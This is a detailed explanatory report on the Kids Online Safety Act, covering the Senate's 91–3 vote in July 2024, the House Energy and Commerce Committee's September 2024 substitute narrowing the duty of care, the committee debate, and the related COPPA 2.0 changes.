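# The House Energy and Commerce Committee's 2024 markup of the Kids Online Safety Act and the bill's stall

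## The Kids Online Safety Act up to the Senate's 91–3 vote in July 2024

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is a proposed United States law on how social media companies, video game makers and similar businesses design their products for users under 17. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not cause certain harms to minors. On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, in a package with a children's privacy bill called COPPA 2.0. In September 2024, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a rewritten KOSA with a narrower duty. House leaders never put either version to a vote of the full chamber, and both lapsed in January 2025. The version of KOSA that the House passed in June 2026 had no duty of care.

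Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the bill. They presented it as the result of five Senate hearings, including one in 2021 at which the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testified (Perrino, 2024, *What's Different About the US House Version*). They also worked closely with parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths. During debate on the day of the vote, Blumenthal called KOSA "a product design bill" and compared it to the rules that put seatbelts and airbags in cars (*Kids Online Safety Act*, Congressional Record, 2024). The comparison also mattered legally, because the First Amendment sharply limits how Congress can regulate speech, and a law about scrolling and notifications is easier to defend than a law about posts.

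Some people doubted that the bill regulated only design, and the sponsors revised it more than once. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on July 27, 2023, and a new version followed on February 15, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker. Senator Chris Van Hollen told the Senate that provisions in the original bill could have permitted political censorship, and that he became a cosponsor only after the sponsors had shifted its focus to design. By July 2024, Blumenthal counted 72 cosponsors.

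### The duty of care in the Senate package

The duty is in section 102 of the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act* (2024), the formal name of the package. A covered platform must "exercise reasonable care" when it creates and runs any design feature, so as to prevent or reduce six groups of harms to minors:

1. anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors, "consistent with evidence-informed ...";
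2. patterns of use that indicate or encourage addiction-like behaviors;
3. physical violence, online bullying and harassment;
4. sexual exploitation and abuse;
5. the promotion and marketing of narcotic drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol;
6. predatory, unfair or deceptive marketing, and other financial harms.

(The first summary by the Congressional Research Service, from August 5, 2024, has only five groups. The last one is missing.)

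The bill defines a design feature as any part of a platform that will encourage or increase minors' frequency of use, time spent or activity on it. Its examples are infinite scrolling, autoplay, rewards for time spent, notifications, personalized recommendations, in-game purchases and filters that alter a user's appearance.

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law. A company breaches such a duty by taking less care than a sensible company would in its position, so harm alone does not prove a breach. If an app kept recommending extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old, the FTC would have to ask whether the company took reasonable steps when it built and ran the recommendation system, such as testing for that pattern and correcting it. The bill did not spell those steps out. Blumenthal defended the open wording as flexibility, since it let the obligations on Instagram or YouTube differ from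 those on a startup. But the wording also made it harder for companies to know what they had to do, and for others to predict how companies would react.

The duty applied to every covered platform, defined as any online platform, online video game, messaging application or video streaming service that minors use or are reasonably likely to use, with no minimum revenue or number of users. The bill exempted internet providers, email, ordinary text messaging, most video conferencing, nonprofits, schools, libraries, news and sports sites, business software and virtual private networks. The duty applied even if a platform did not know that a particular user was a minor, although most of the bill's other obligations required that knowledge.

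The duty in Section 102 did not require a platform to stop a minor from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content", or to block access to information about preventing or mitigating the listed harms. A teenager who searched for "anorexia" could still get results, and a recovery forum could stay open to her. The duty did apply to anything the platform later recommended to her without being asked.

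The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have enforced the bill, treating a violation like a breach of its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could also have sued over the bill's safeguards, disclosures and audits, but not over the duty of care in section 102. Nor could they have used a breach of that section as the basis of liability in a suit under state law. These limits would have kept 50 state attorneys general, with very different politics, from each deciding what counts as a harm to a minor's mental health.

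Senators still disagreed on the floor about whether state attorneys general could enforce the bill. In the July 25 debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, said the bill gave every state attorney general an "unlimited right" of action. Blumenthal answered that "there is no empowering of attorneys general to enforce this measure". Neither description fits the text, which did not let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care, the provision Paul was attacking, but did let them enforce much of the rest of the bill.

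### Safeguards, audits, algorithms and COPPA 2.0

The other obligations were more concrete. A platform that knew a user was a minor would have to offer settings that limit who can contact the minor, hide personal data from other users, restrict location sharing, curb features such as autoplay and give some control over personalized recommendations. These settings would default to the most protective level available. Parents would get tools to see a minor's privacy settings, restrict purchases and limit time on the platform. For children under 13, parents could also change those settings, and the tools would be on by default.

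The bill defined "know" as having actual knowledge or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The FTC or a state attorney general would consider, among other things, whether a reasonable and prudent person would have realized that the user was a minor. The bill did not require platforms to verify ages or to gather age data that they were not already collecting. Paul predicted that sites would nonetheless end up asking everyone for identification.

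Platforms built mainly around user-generated content, with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States, would also have to publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit. A separate part of the package covered recommendation algorithms for users of every age. A platform that ranks content using data a person did not supply for that purpose, such as browsing history, would have to disclose this and let the person switch easily to a ranking that does not use such data. That ranking could still use search terms and the accounts the person follows. The package would override only state rules that conflicted with it, and states could still protect minors more strongly.

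Senators Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana wrote COPPA 2.0, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. Markey had introduced the first version in 2011. The bill would amend the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which covers only children under 13, to protect teenagers under 17 as well. It would ban advertising that targets minors through their personal data, restrict data collection to what a service needs, and let teenagers and the parents of younger children delete the data a company holds. It would also widen the 1998 law's actual-knowledge test to KOSA's "fairly implied" standard. The bill complements KOSA, which addresses the features that hold minors' attention, by limiting some of the ways companies make money from that attention.

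### How a bill gets through the House

Both chambers have to pass a bill in identical words before it can go to the president. If the House passes its own version of a Senate bill, nothing becomes law until one chamber accepts the other's text or the two agree on a compromise.

In the House, KOSA went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where a subcommittee took it up first. A markup is the meeting at which members debate a bill, amend it and vote on whether to send it on. They often begin by adopting a substitute, an amendment that replaces the bill's entire text, so the bill the committee approves can differ greatly from the one its sponsors introduced. Under the rules in the committee's *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), members normally get three days to read a bill but only 24 hours to read a substitute.

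Committees settle many questions by voice vote. Members call out aye or no, the chair judges which side has won, and nobody records how each member voted. One-fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote instead, so a voice vote may mean broad agreement or only that too few members wanted a recorded one.

Committee approval does not guarantee a bill a vote by the full House. The majority party's leaders control the schedule and can stop a bill by never calling it up. Members can force a vote through a discharge petition, but that takes signatures from a majority of the House, and few in the leaders' own party like to sign one. In 2024 the main leaders were Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, both Louisiana Republicans. Delay also favors leaders who want to stop a bill, because bills lapse if they have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress. Sponsors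 then have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over. For KOSA the deadline was January 3, 2025.

### The House bill and the cancelled markup of June 2024

KOSA had no House counterpart until April 9, 2024, when Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, introduced H.R. 7891 with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce the same day, according to the official list of actions reproduced by LegiPlex. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, also introduced the House version of COPPA 2.0, H.R. 7890, that day, with Castor among the sponsors.

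H.R. 7891 followed the Senate's KOSA in most respects but put the duty of care only on "high impact" companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), as Bilirakis introduced it, defined these as platforms and online games mainly for user-generated content with at least $2.5 billion in annual revenue or 150 million monthly users worldwide. The committee changed those figures and much else in September. Perrino reported that Castor wanted the House and Senate texts to end up identical, and he expected an "uphill battle" to get the bill through committee and onto the floor in an election year.

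Bilirakis' subcommittee, which was responsible for the bill, forwarded it to the full committee by voice vote on May 23. Axios' *Privacy bills survive E&C subcommittee* (2024) reports that members still had reservations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, found the duty of care unclear. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, feared that cautious companies would filter too much and cut young people off from helpful content.

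At the same meeting the subcommittee advanced the American Privacy Rights Act, a much larger bill to set national rules on personal data for people of all ages. It was the priority of the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican who was about to retire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), it also contained provisions similar to those in the House's COPPA 2.0. The children's privacy rules therefore depended on the fate of the general privacy bill. Johnson, Scalise and the majority whip, Tom Emmer, had already let it be known that they wanted major changes to that bill.

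Rodgers scheduled a full-committee markup for 10 a.m. on June 27 anyway. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Announces Full Committee Markup of 11 Bills* (2024) lists both KOSA and the privacy bill, along with measures on telehealth and AM radio. The day before the meeting, Johnson and Scalise spoke with the committee's Republicans without her, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, cites in *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. Two minutes before the markup was due to start, a staff member told the people waiting in the hearing room that it had been canceled, Axios reported in *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024).

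House leaders objected that week to the privacy bill. In an interview for The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition* (2024), Scalise singled out the bill's private right of action, which would have let individuals sue companies for damages. Pallone called the leaders' interference "outrageous". Rodgers's office would not explain why she had cancelled the markup for all 11 bills. KOSA does not seem to have prompted the cancellation, but it was delayed too, and it still lacked the full committee's approval when the Senate voted a month later.

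### The Senate vote

On July 23, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer proposed the combined text of KOSA and COPPA 2.0 as an amendment to S. 2073, a minor bill on outdated agency reports (Congressional Record, 2024). The House had already passed that bill with changes and returned it to the Senate. If the Senate sent it back with the new text, the House could accept it in a single floor vote and skip its committees. Scheduling that vote would still be up to Johnson and Scalise.

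On July 25 the Senate voted 86–1 to end debate, with only Paul opposed. Five days later it passed the package 91–3. Paul again voted no, arguing that a duty over mental health would end up regulating speech. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, also voted no. The Hill's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills* reports that Wyden feared the bill could lead to lawsuits against services that offer encryption or anonymity, and that a future administration might press companies to censor "gay, trans and reproductive health information".

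Blumenthal, one of the bill's sponsors, said that day that he expected it to become law in the fall. His co-sponsor, Blackburn, told the Senate that "the House leadership is supporting it", but within weeks House leaders were voicing doubts.

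## How the House substitute of September 2024 changed the duty of care

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024) circulated on September 17, 2024, the day before the full committee's markup. Much of the 63-page text repeats the bill Bilirakis had introduced in April, with small edits, but the duty of care is very different.

The differences between the substitute and the package the Senate had just passed arose in two rounds. Some dated from April, when the House bill as introduced departed from the Senate's KOSA, and the rest came with the substitute. The table sets out the duty in all three texts, each of which also covers physical violence and sexual exploitation and abuse.

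| | House bill, April 2024 | Senate package, July 2024 | Substitute, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | High impact online companies ($2.5 billion in revenue or 150 million users) | Every covered platform | High impact online companies ($1 billion or 100 million users) |
| What they must do | Exercise reasonable care in any design feature | Same as April bill | Design features "to reasonably prevent and mitigate" harms |
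| Mental health | Five named conditions, including depression and eating disorders | Same as April bill | Only serious emotional disturbance likely to result from promoted dangerous acts |
| Overuse | Patterns of use that indicate or encourage compulsive usage | Patterns of use that indicate or encourage addiction-like behaviors | Compulsive usage, by known minors |
| Bullying | Cyberbullying and discriminatory harassment | Online bullying and harassment | Criminal threats against a specific minor |
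| Tobacco, gambling, alcohol | Promotion and marketing | Promotion and marketing | Marketing, to known minors |
| Deceptive marketing and financial harms | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous acts | Not listed | Not listed | Promotion of "inherently dangerous acts" |

### What the House bill already had

The April bill had already limited the duty of care to high impact online companies. The substitute extended the duty to more companies by lowering both size thresholds. A company had to meet only one of them. Meeting the user threshold meant reaching it in at least three of the previous 12 months.

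Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had used the April text to list the companies within the limit. The list, in Tech Oversight Project's *Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) House Bill (H.R. 7891) Memo*, names Meta, Google, TikTok, Snapchat, X, Reddit, Discord and eight others. Two of those eight, Netflix and Disney+, look like mistakes, since they are not mainly platforms for user-generated content. The group objected that the limit left out smaller platforms, many of which have no staff working on user safety. Perrino said in April that the Senate had written its duty broadly partly to reach anonymous messaging apps, which come and go in popularity. Lower thresholds would have done little to reach those apps.

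The House's knowledge standard, the test of whether a platform counts as knowing that a user is a minor, also dated from April. It had three tiers:

- A high impact online company knew if it "knew or should have known".
- A mid-sized platform knew if it had knowledge or "acted in willful disregard" of the user's age. This tier took in platforms with at least $200 million in annual gross revenue that collected personal information from at least 200,000 people.
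- Every other covered platform needed actual knowledge.

Suppose a girl signs up with a false birth year and then posts every week about ninth grade. A high impact company should probably have known her age if it already analyzed those posts to choose her advertisements. For a mid-sized platform, the FTC would need evidence of something closer to deliberately ignoring her age, such as a manager telling a moderator who had flagged the account to drop the matter. A small platform would not be liable unless it actually knew her age.

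For the largest companies, this is close to the Senate's standard, which is based on what a reasonable and prudent person would have known. But the Senate applied that standard to platforms of every size, and Common Sense Media wanted the House to do the same. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Senate package would have required the FTC to publish guidance on how it judged knowledge, while H.R. 7891 would not.

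Only high impact companies owed the duty of care, so the two weaker tests never applied to that duty. They affected the safeguards and parental tools, which every covered platform had to offer to users it knew were minors.

### "Reasonable care" becomes "reasonably prevent"

The April version of the House bill required a high impact company to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". The substitute required it to "create and implement its design features to reasonably prevent and mitigate" the listed harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed KOSA, called the change superficial. In EFF's view, a company would still be liable if it failed to filter user content "reasonably".

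That is probably what a court would ask. The section kept the title "Duty of care", and a new sentence said that a company's design features should suit the nature and scope of its activities, which sounds like an ordinary reasonableness test. But "reasonable care" in negligence law describes how a company behaves, while "reasonably" in the new sentence describes the prevention of harm. The text doesn't settle whether this required more or less than reasonable care. The FTC could have argued that features which prevented little harm breached the duty, however carefully the company had designed them. A company could have answered that Congress dropped the familiar term in order to require less.

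### The six harms

The list of harms changed much more than the verb did. A high impact company had to address:

1. physical violence and harassment;
2. sexual exploitation and abuse;
3. the promotion and marketing of narcotic drugs;
4. the promotion of inherently dangerous acts likely to cause serious bodily harm, serious emotional disturbance or death;
5. compulsive usage, for a user the company knows is a minor;
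6. the marketing of tobacco products, gambling or alcohol, for a user the company knows is a minor.

The definitions narrow this list further. "Harassment" means a threat against a specific minor that involves or alludes to violence or unlawful conduct and is a federal crime. This excludes classmates mocking a boy's weight in a group chat for months, as well as threats that break only state law. The definition of sexual exploitation, a list of federal crimes, is the same in all three texts.

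The bill defined "compulsive usage" as persistent and repetitive use that substantially limits a major life activity, such as eating, sleeping, learning or concentrating. It took the idea of a major life activity from disability law. The substitute kept the provision on compulsive usage, although BakerHostetler (2024), a law firm, wrote the week after the markup that it had been removed. The substitute did remove the broader phrase about patterns of use that "indicate or encourage" such usage, which would have let the FTC act on warning signs. It also added the condition that the company know the user is a minor. Neither the April bill nor the Senate package made any part of the duty depend on that knowledge.

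The substitute's definition was wider than the April bill's in one respect. The April bill counted repetitive behavior only if it was reasonably likely to cause a mental health disorder, but under the substitute, lost sleep could be enough without any disorder. Common Sense Media had asked for a definition based on impaired functioning. The substitute moved partway toward that, though the group wanted to include use that was merely likely to impair a minor.

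The duty of care still covered mental health, but more narrowly. The substitute removed the five conditions that both earlier texts named, from anxiety to suicidal behaviors, as harms in their own right. That left "serious emotional disturbance", which the bill defined as a diagnosable mental, behavioral or emotional disorder, present in the past year, that substantially interferes with a minor's life in the family, at school or in the community. Even this counted only as a likely result of promoting an inherently dangerous act. A feed that made a teenager severely depressed by showing her prettier and richer people would not have breached the duty on that ground, even if there was clear evidence that it had caused her depression.

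The bill did not define "inherently dangerous acts" or what counts as promoting one. EFF argued that the phrase could cover legal and useful material on subjects from abortion and gender-affirming care to tackle football. The objection is stronger here than against the rest of the list, much of which the bill tied to federal crimes. Football injures many teenagers, and a hostile FTC might well have called some medical treatments inherently dangerous. But the agency would still have had to show that the act was likely to cause one of the three serious results. Like the Senate's duty, the substitute also let minors search for material and platforms offer resources on preventing harm.

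### The clause on viewpoint

The substitute partly addressed this worry with a clause that the other two texts lacked, oddly placed in the definition of "design feature". It would have barred government entities from enforcing KOSA "based upon a specific viewpoint" of constitutionally protected speech that reaches a user through a design feature. The FTC could not, for instance, pursue platforms for recommending videos that support gender transition but not for recommending videos that oppose it. State attorneys general would have faced the same limit when enforcing other parts of the bill.

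EFF thought the clause would have no real effect. The First Amendment already forbids most enforcement of this kind, so the clause mainly restated existing law, though it would have given companies a defense in the statute. It also did not stop companies from removing a whole subject to avoid trouble, since they could do that without any enforcement.

A harder problem is how the clause fits with the fourth harm. If one video urges viewers to try a dangerous stunt and another warns them against it, the FTC has to treat the two differently to enforce a rule on "promotion", and the difference between them is arguably one of viewpoint. The text does not limit the clause to opinions on public controversies, though a court might have read it that way.

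### Enforcement, state laws, safeguards and audits

The three texts have nearly the same enforcement provisions. Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care. *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2024) explains this as a way to get a more uniform standard. The substitute added that if the FTC joined a state attorney general's case over another part of the bill, the FTC could move the case to federal court.

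The substitute also left the rule on state laws unchanged, so a state that found the House duty too narrow could have written a broader one.

The substitute's safeguards for known minors were weaker than the U.S. Senate's in some ways and stronger in others. Neither House text had the Senate's requirements to hide a minor's personal data from other users and restrict location sharing. But the Senate let a platform offer either a way to opt out of personalized recommendations or a way to limit their categories, while the substitute required both a way to limit categories and a choice to opt in. Since safeguards had to start at their most protective setting, personalized recommendations would presumably have been off at first. The substitute also banned market research on known minors without a parent's consent, while the Senate package only required the FTC to issue guidance.

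The substitute kept the annual independent audits for the same platforms, and the public reports still had to describe foreseeable risks to minors, but the required contents became less detailed. The April bill and the Senate package both required a platform to report the prevalence of content related to each listed harm and how it intended to address the risks, including by removing design features or adapting its recommendation system. The substitute required the number of complaints the platform received and a description of the measures it "may take, if any". It also let companies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and it dropped the five or more studies of social media's harms that both earlier texts had ordered from the National Academy of Sciences.

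### One feed under both duties

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses an app large enough to count as a high impact online company. For several weeks its feed recommends extreme dieting videos to her, then a challenge in which teenagers choke themselves until they pass out. Autoplay keeps her watching until 3 a.m. on most school nights.

The dieting videos are a straightforward case under the Senate's duty, which lists eating disorders. Under the substitute, the FTC would first have to show that the videos promoted an inherently dangerous act. A video that tells viewers to eat nothing for a week probably does, but one of a very thin woman describing her breakfast probably does not, even if the feed shows the girl 200 such videos and she becomes ill. The harm in such cases often comes from seeing many videos, and the substitute's wording fits single acts better.

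The choking challenge is the clearest case under the substitute, because choking can kill and the FTC would not have to show that the company knew the girl's age. The company could still argue that an automated recommendation is not "promotion", or that it had reasonable measures in place and this video got past them. The Senate's list, by contrast, has no obvious place for the challenge, because nobody is attacking the girl and a teenager who copies a dare is not necessarily suicidal.

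If autoplay keeps a girl on an app late into the night, it could fall under either duty. The Senate's duty depends on whether her use shows or encourages "addiction-like" behavior, a phrase the package does not define. The substitute's test is more concrete because it names sleeping as a life activity. Months of sleeping three or four hours a night would be strong evidence of a substantial limit, but a few late nights would not. The FTC would also have to prove that the company knew or should have known that she was a minor, which could be the hardest part if she had lied about her birthday.

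If it could prove that, the substitute's safeguards might have done more for her than its duty of care. The app would have had to limit autoplay for her by default and, on the most likely reading, turn off personalized recommendations, and a state attorney general could have sued if it did not. It is unclear whether she could then have turned the recommendations on herself, because the bill described opting in as the minor's choice but named only a parent as someone who could change the default.

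## The committee debate and vote of September 18, 2024

The full committee met on a Wednesday morning to mark up KOSA, COPPA 2.0 and 14 other bills, on subjects from nursing home staffing to AM radio, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 16 Bills, Full Committee* (2024). Several parents whose children had died attended. The day before, Meta had announced stricter default settings for teenagers on Instagram, which Castor said it should have done years earlier. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, complained that members had received the new KOSA text only at noon on Tuesday.

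*Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* (Miller, 2024) contains a lightly edited transcript of the debate. Most speakers praised Bilirakis and Castor for their work, but many objected to the result. Some thought the new duty of care was too weak, while others thought it was still too broad or vague.

### The case that the duty was too weak

Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat and a doctor, correctly objected that the substitute no longer named anxiety, depression, eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors. He also told the committee, incorrectly, that the bill now guarded only against physical violence and harassment. It listed five other harms, including sexual exploitation, drug promotion and compulsive usage.

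Ruiz put a letter from 97 bereaved parents into the record, and Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, read it aloud. The parents blamed social media for their children's deaths from suicide, fentanyl poisoning and accidents. In the letter, reproduced in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Amendments to H.R. 7891, Kids Online Safety* (2024), they wrote that they were "appalled" by the substitute and asked the committee to restore the Senate's duty of care and then act quickly. Less than two weeks earlier, more than 100 grieving families had asked House leaders to hold a floor vote on KOSA by the end of the year, according to ParentsSOS's *Survivor Parents to House Leadership* (2024).

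The parents' complaint was strongest on depression and eating disorders. The substitute weakened the bill less on the other causes of death in the letter, since it still covered the promotion of narcotics and added an item on dangerous acts. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited Nylah Anderson in support of the bill. She was a child from his state who died copying a choking challenge she saw on TikTok, a case the substitute covered better than the Senate's bill did.

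The parents also wrote that social media had caused a 156% increase in suicide among 12- to 16-year-olds and a 350% increase in opioid deaths among minors, but gave no source. Castor cited a more modest figure from the surgeon general, that adolescents who use social media for more than three hours a day are twice as likely to show symptoms of anxiety and depression. Even that figure does not show how much of the harm social media causes, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online.

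Angie Craig, a Minnesota Democrat and a cosponsor of KOSA, said she had been ready to vote yes until she saw the changes. She spoke of Devin Norring, who died at 19 after buying a fake pill on Snapchat, and said the Senate bill could have protected him. Both versions covered the promotion of narcotics and protected only users under 17, so his case is a weak example of the difference between them.

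DeGette made the more technical objection that the limit to "inherently dangerous" acts left out acts that are not dangerous in themselves but are likely to cause serious harm. For instance, a company whose app promoted fasting to an anorexic 14-year-old could argue that fasting is not inherently dangerous because many adults do it safely.

Castor, who had helped negotiate the text, called it "a weakened version from what passed the United States Senate" and said she might not support it on the House floor. She still asked the committee to approve it, on the understanding that it would move back toward the Senate's bill. Moving it back would have been difficult because the text reflected negotiations with Republican leaders, and Axios reported that changing it risked losing their support.

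### The case that the duty regulated speech

Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said he would vote for the bill reluctantly because it gave parents useful tools. But he did not believe the FTC could regulate algorithms without regulating content. A recommendation system determines which posts people see, so requiring a company to change the system also requires it to show some posts less. He predicted that the committee would soon hold hearings on companies that had throttled lawful content to avoid liability.

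He also thought the bill might give parents false hope. If the FTC enforced it firmly, platforms would censor, and if the FTC enforced it lightly, children would be no safer. He preferred to ban social media for children under 16, with age verification. He had filed an amendment to do that but did not offer it. A ban would have avoided giving the FTC power over algorithms, but it would have cut those children off from far more lawful speech than KOSA would have.

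Crenshaw weakened his case by misquoting the bill. He said it covered "serious emotional distress" and joked that his own speeches caused his colleagues plenty of that. The bill's term was "serious emotional disturbance", which required a diagnosable disorder. Jeff Duncan, a South Carolina Republican, quoted the term correctly but asked who would define it. Bilirakis answered that federal health agencies already used it for children whose mental illness limits their daily lives. His answer settled what the term means, but not how the FTC would show that a recommendation was likely to cause such a disorder.

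Bilirakis replied more broadly that KOSA dealt with the design code behind a platform, not with what people post on it. He said the clause barring enforcement based on viewpoint would stop officials from using the law against opinions they disliked. He also argued that the shorter list of harms would survive in court because the government has a compelling interest in stopping harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

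Crenshaw's objection was about platforms suppressing whole subjects, which the viewpoint clause does not address. A company that stopped recommending all videos about fasting, whether for or against it, would be treating both viewpoints alike.

Bilirakis's distinction between design and content works for only some features. One way to test it is to ask whether the harm would remain if the content were different. A boy kept awake until 3 a.m. by autoplay loses the same sleep whether he is watching cooking videos or political speeches, so the FTC could require a limit regardless of what he watches. But if an app recommends a choking challenge, the danger comes from the video itself, and the app can remove that danger only by showing him something else. The substitute's item on compulsive usage therefore fits Bilirakis's description fairly well, while its item on dangerous acts fits Crenshaw's.

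EFF argued that vague liability would lead platforms to censor even if officials never brought a case. A large platform earns almost nothing from any one video about addiction or self-harm, and it may be cheaper to stop recommending the whole subject than to have lawyers work out which videos are safe. Videos by people who have recovered could disappear along with the harmful ones.

The ACLU (2024) had made a similar argument in a letter to the committee the day before the markup. It feared that officials would call abortion or gender-affirming care a cause of "serious bodily harm", and that platforms would remove information about both in advance. The letter did not mention that an act causing such harm also had to be inherently dangerous, a condition that would have made such a case harder to bring. Neither group estimated how much lawful material platforms would remove, and the substitute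 would still have let minors search for it. But the incentive they described is plausible, and platforms' lawyers could not have relied on the FTC to read an undefined phrase narrowly.

The ACLU also expected companies to collect more data about everyone to work out who was a minor. Crenshaw, by contrast, listed the bill's planned study of age verification among its good points.

### Obernolte's 48 hours

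Obernolte, who had called the duty of care unclear in May, tried to amend it. He read the operative sentence aloud and pointed out that it listed harms without saying what a company had to do about them. He said lawyers were still arguing about a law he had written too vaguely as a state legislator.

Obernolte gave the example of a child who is bullied online. Someone notifies the company, which takes the post down after 48 hours, but the child dies by suicide. He imagined the parents in court, disputing whether 48 hours was reasonable, with a single personal injury lawyer against the company's "army of lawyers." He said the company would win nine times out of ten. He wanted Congress to set the deadline in the bill, for instance by requiring removal within 24 hours of notice, and to add 30 to 50 other specific steps.

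The problem he described is real, but his example doesn't fit the substitute. Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, so the parents could not have sued under it. The duty also covered harassment only if it amounted to a federal criminal threat, which most bullying does not. A deadline for deleting posts would be much clearer than a duty of care, but it would regulate content more directly than anything in the bill.

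Bilirakis opposed the amendment. He said that KOSA was meant to prevent harm, not just respond to it, and that Obernolte's phrase "reasonable measures" was even vaguer than the existing text and would let companies do the bare minimum. The criticism was fair, and Obernolte himself said the amendment did not completely solve the problem. But Bilirakis's objection did not make it any clearer to companies what the duty required. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote, and Bilirakis promised to keep working with Obernolte.

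### Voting for leverage

Many members wanted to change the bill after it left the committee, but they disagreed about whether voting for it or against it would do more to bring about those changes. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, called it a good bill but said she would vote against it. She was sure the House and Senate would negotiate a final text, and she thought the House would have no reason to improve its version if everyone had already voted for it.

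Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, agreed that the bill needed work but favored advancing it. He argued that there could be no negotiation unless the House passed something first, and he feared that leaders would not bring the bill up at all without "at least a decent vote" in committee. He did not expect them to bring it up before the November election in any case. DeGette suggested withdrawing the bill, spending a couple of weeks fixing it and then voting. Walberg thought delay was exactly what the technology companies wanted. IAPP counted 29 working days between September 23 and the end of the Congress on which both chambers would be in session.

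Griffith had the stronger argument. Eshoo's plan depended on House leaders bringing a bill that many committee members disliked to the floor, and she gave no reason why they would. But a large majority for the substitute would have made it harder to argue later that the House wanted something stronger. Rodgers told members that voting no was easy and voting yes was hard. John Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, objected that voting no was not easy for anyone who wanted the bill to keep moving.

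Each side also said that the large technology companies wanted the other side to win. Bilirakis told members that "big tech wants you to vote no". DeGette resented the implication, and Bilirakis said he had not meant to accuse anyone of being in the companies' pocket. Ruiz then argued that the companies wanted members to vote yes, because the House bill would be easier on them than the Senate's.

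The industry publicly opposed both versions. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, said the changes had not reduced its concerns, according to Roll Call's *Teen group, tech critics push for stronger online safety measure*. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed KOSA as a threat to reproductive care and LGBTQ+ teenagers. Their opposition partly supports Bilirakis, but as Ruiz argued, a company could oppose both bills and still prefer the weaker one.

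### COPPA 2.0 and parents' access to teenagers' data

The committee then turned to COPPA 2.0, which was less contentious. Castor said that the House version left the Senate's text "generally intact." *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7890* (Walberg, 2024) kept the Senate's ban on targeted advertising to minors but still let companies match advertisements to the content of a page or to a user's current search. Walberg supported the ban by citing a test by the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit. The group had submitted advertisements for drug parties, alcohol and pro-eating-disorder content to Meta, aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds. He said that Meta had approved all of them within five minutes.

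One of the two main changes in the COPPA 2.0 substitute was a three-tier knowledge standard like KOSA's, but with a much higher bar for the top tier. A company had to have both 300 million monthly users and revenue of "$3,00,000,000", a misprint, probably for $3 billion. A video app with 200 million users and $2 billion in revenue would be responsible under KOSA if it should have known that a girl was 14, but under COPPA 2.0 the FTC would have to show that the app knew or willfully disregarded her age.

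The other change gave parents of teenagers the right to obtain, correct and delete the data a company held on their child. Pallone called this a "back door" for parents to snoop on their children. He said that privacy from one's parents is a natural part of growing up, and that a teenager abused by a parent might depend on the internet for help that the parent would want to cut off.

Walberg replied that teenagers could still consent for themselves and join a site without permission, and that companies would not have to show parents everything automatically. If a parent and a teenager disagreed about deleting something, he said, "that's parenthood". He compared the new right to having a parent in the passenger seat while a teenager learns to drive.

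Walberg described the text accurately, but his only answer about abusive parents was that they were a minority. After a parent asked and proved their identity, the company would have had to provide a way to obtain "any personal information collected from the teen". The substitute made no exception for a teenager who objected or a parent suspected of abuse. Pallone exaggerated when he spoke of every click online, because a parent would have had to go to each company separately, but a single account on some apps could reveal a great deal. An exception for abuse might have met part of his objection, though companies would have struggled to judge such claims.

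Pallone also offered three privacy amendments and withdrew all of them:

- The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7890* (2024), would have replaced COPPA 2.0 with the American Privacy Rights Act, minus the right of individuals to sue and the express override of state laws.
- The second would have barred companies from collecting, using, keeping or disclosing minors' data unless this was necessary to provide a product or service, with a few exceptions. Pallone said that COPPA 2.0 let companies use the data they had collected for whatever they liked. That went too far, since the substitute required new consent for any purpose materially different from the one originally disclosed. But a company could have disclosed very broad purposes at the start.
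- The third would have stopped data brokers, which sell personal information they did not collect from the person directly, from handling minors' data at all. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that Congress had already barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and Russia, and she saw no reason to let them sell children's data to everyone else.

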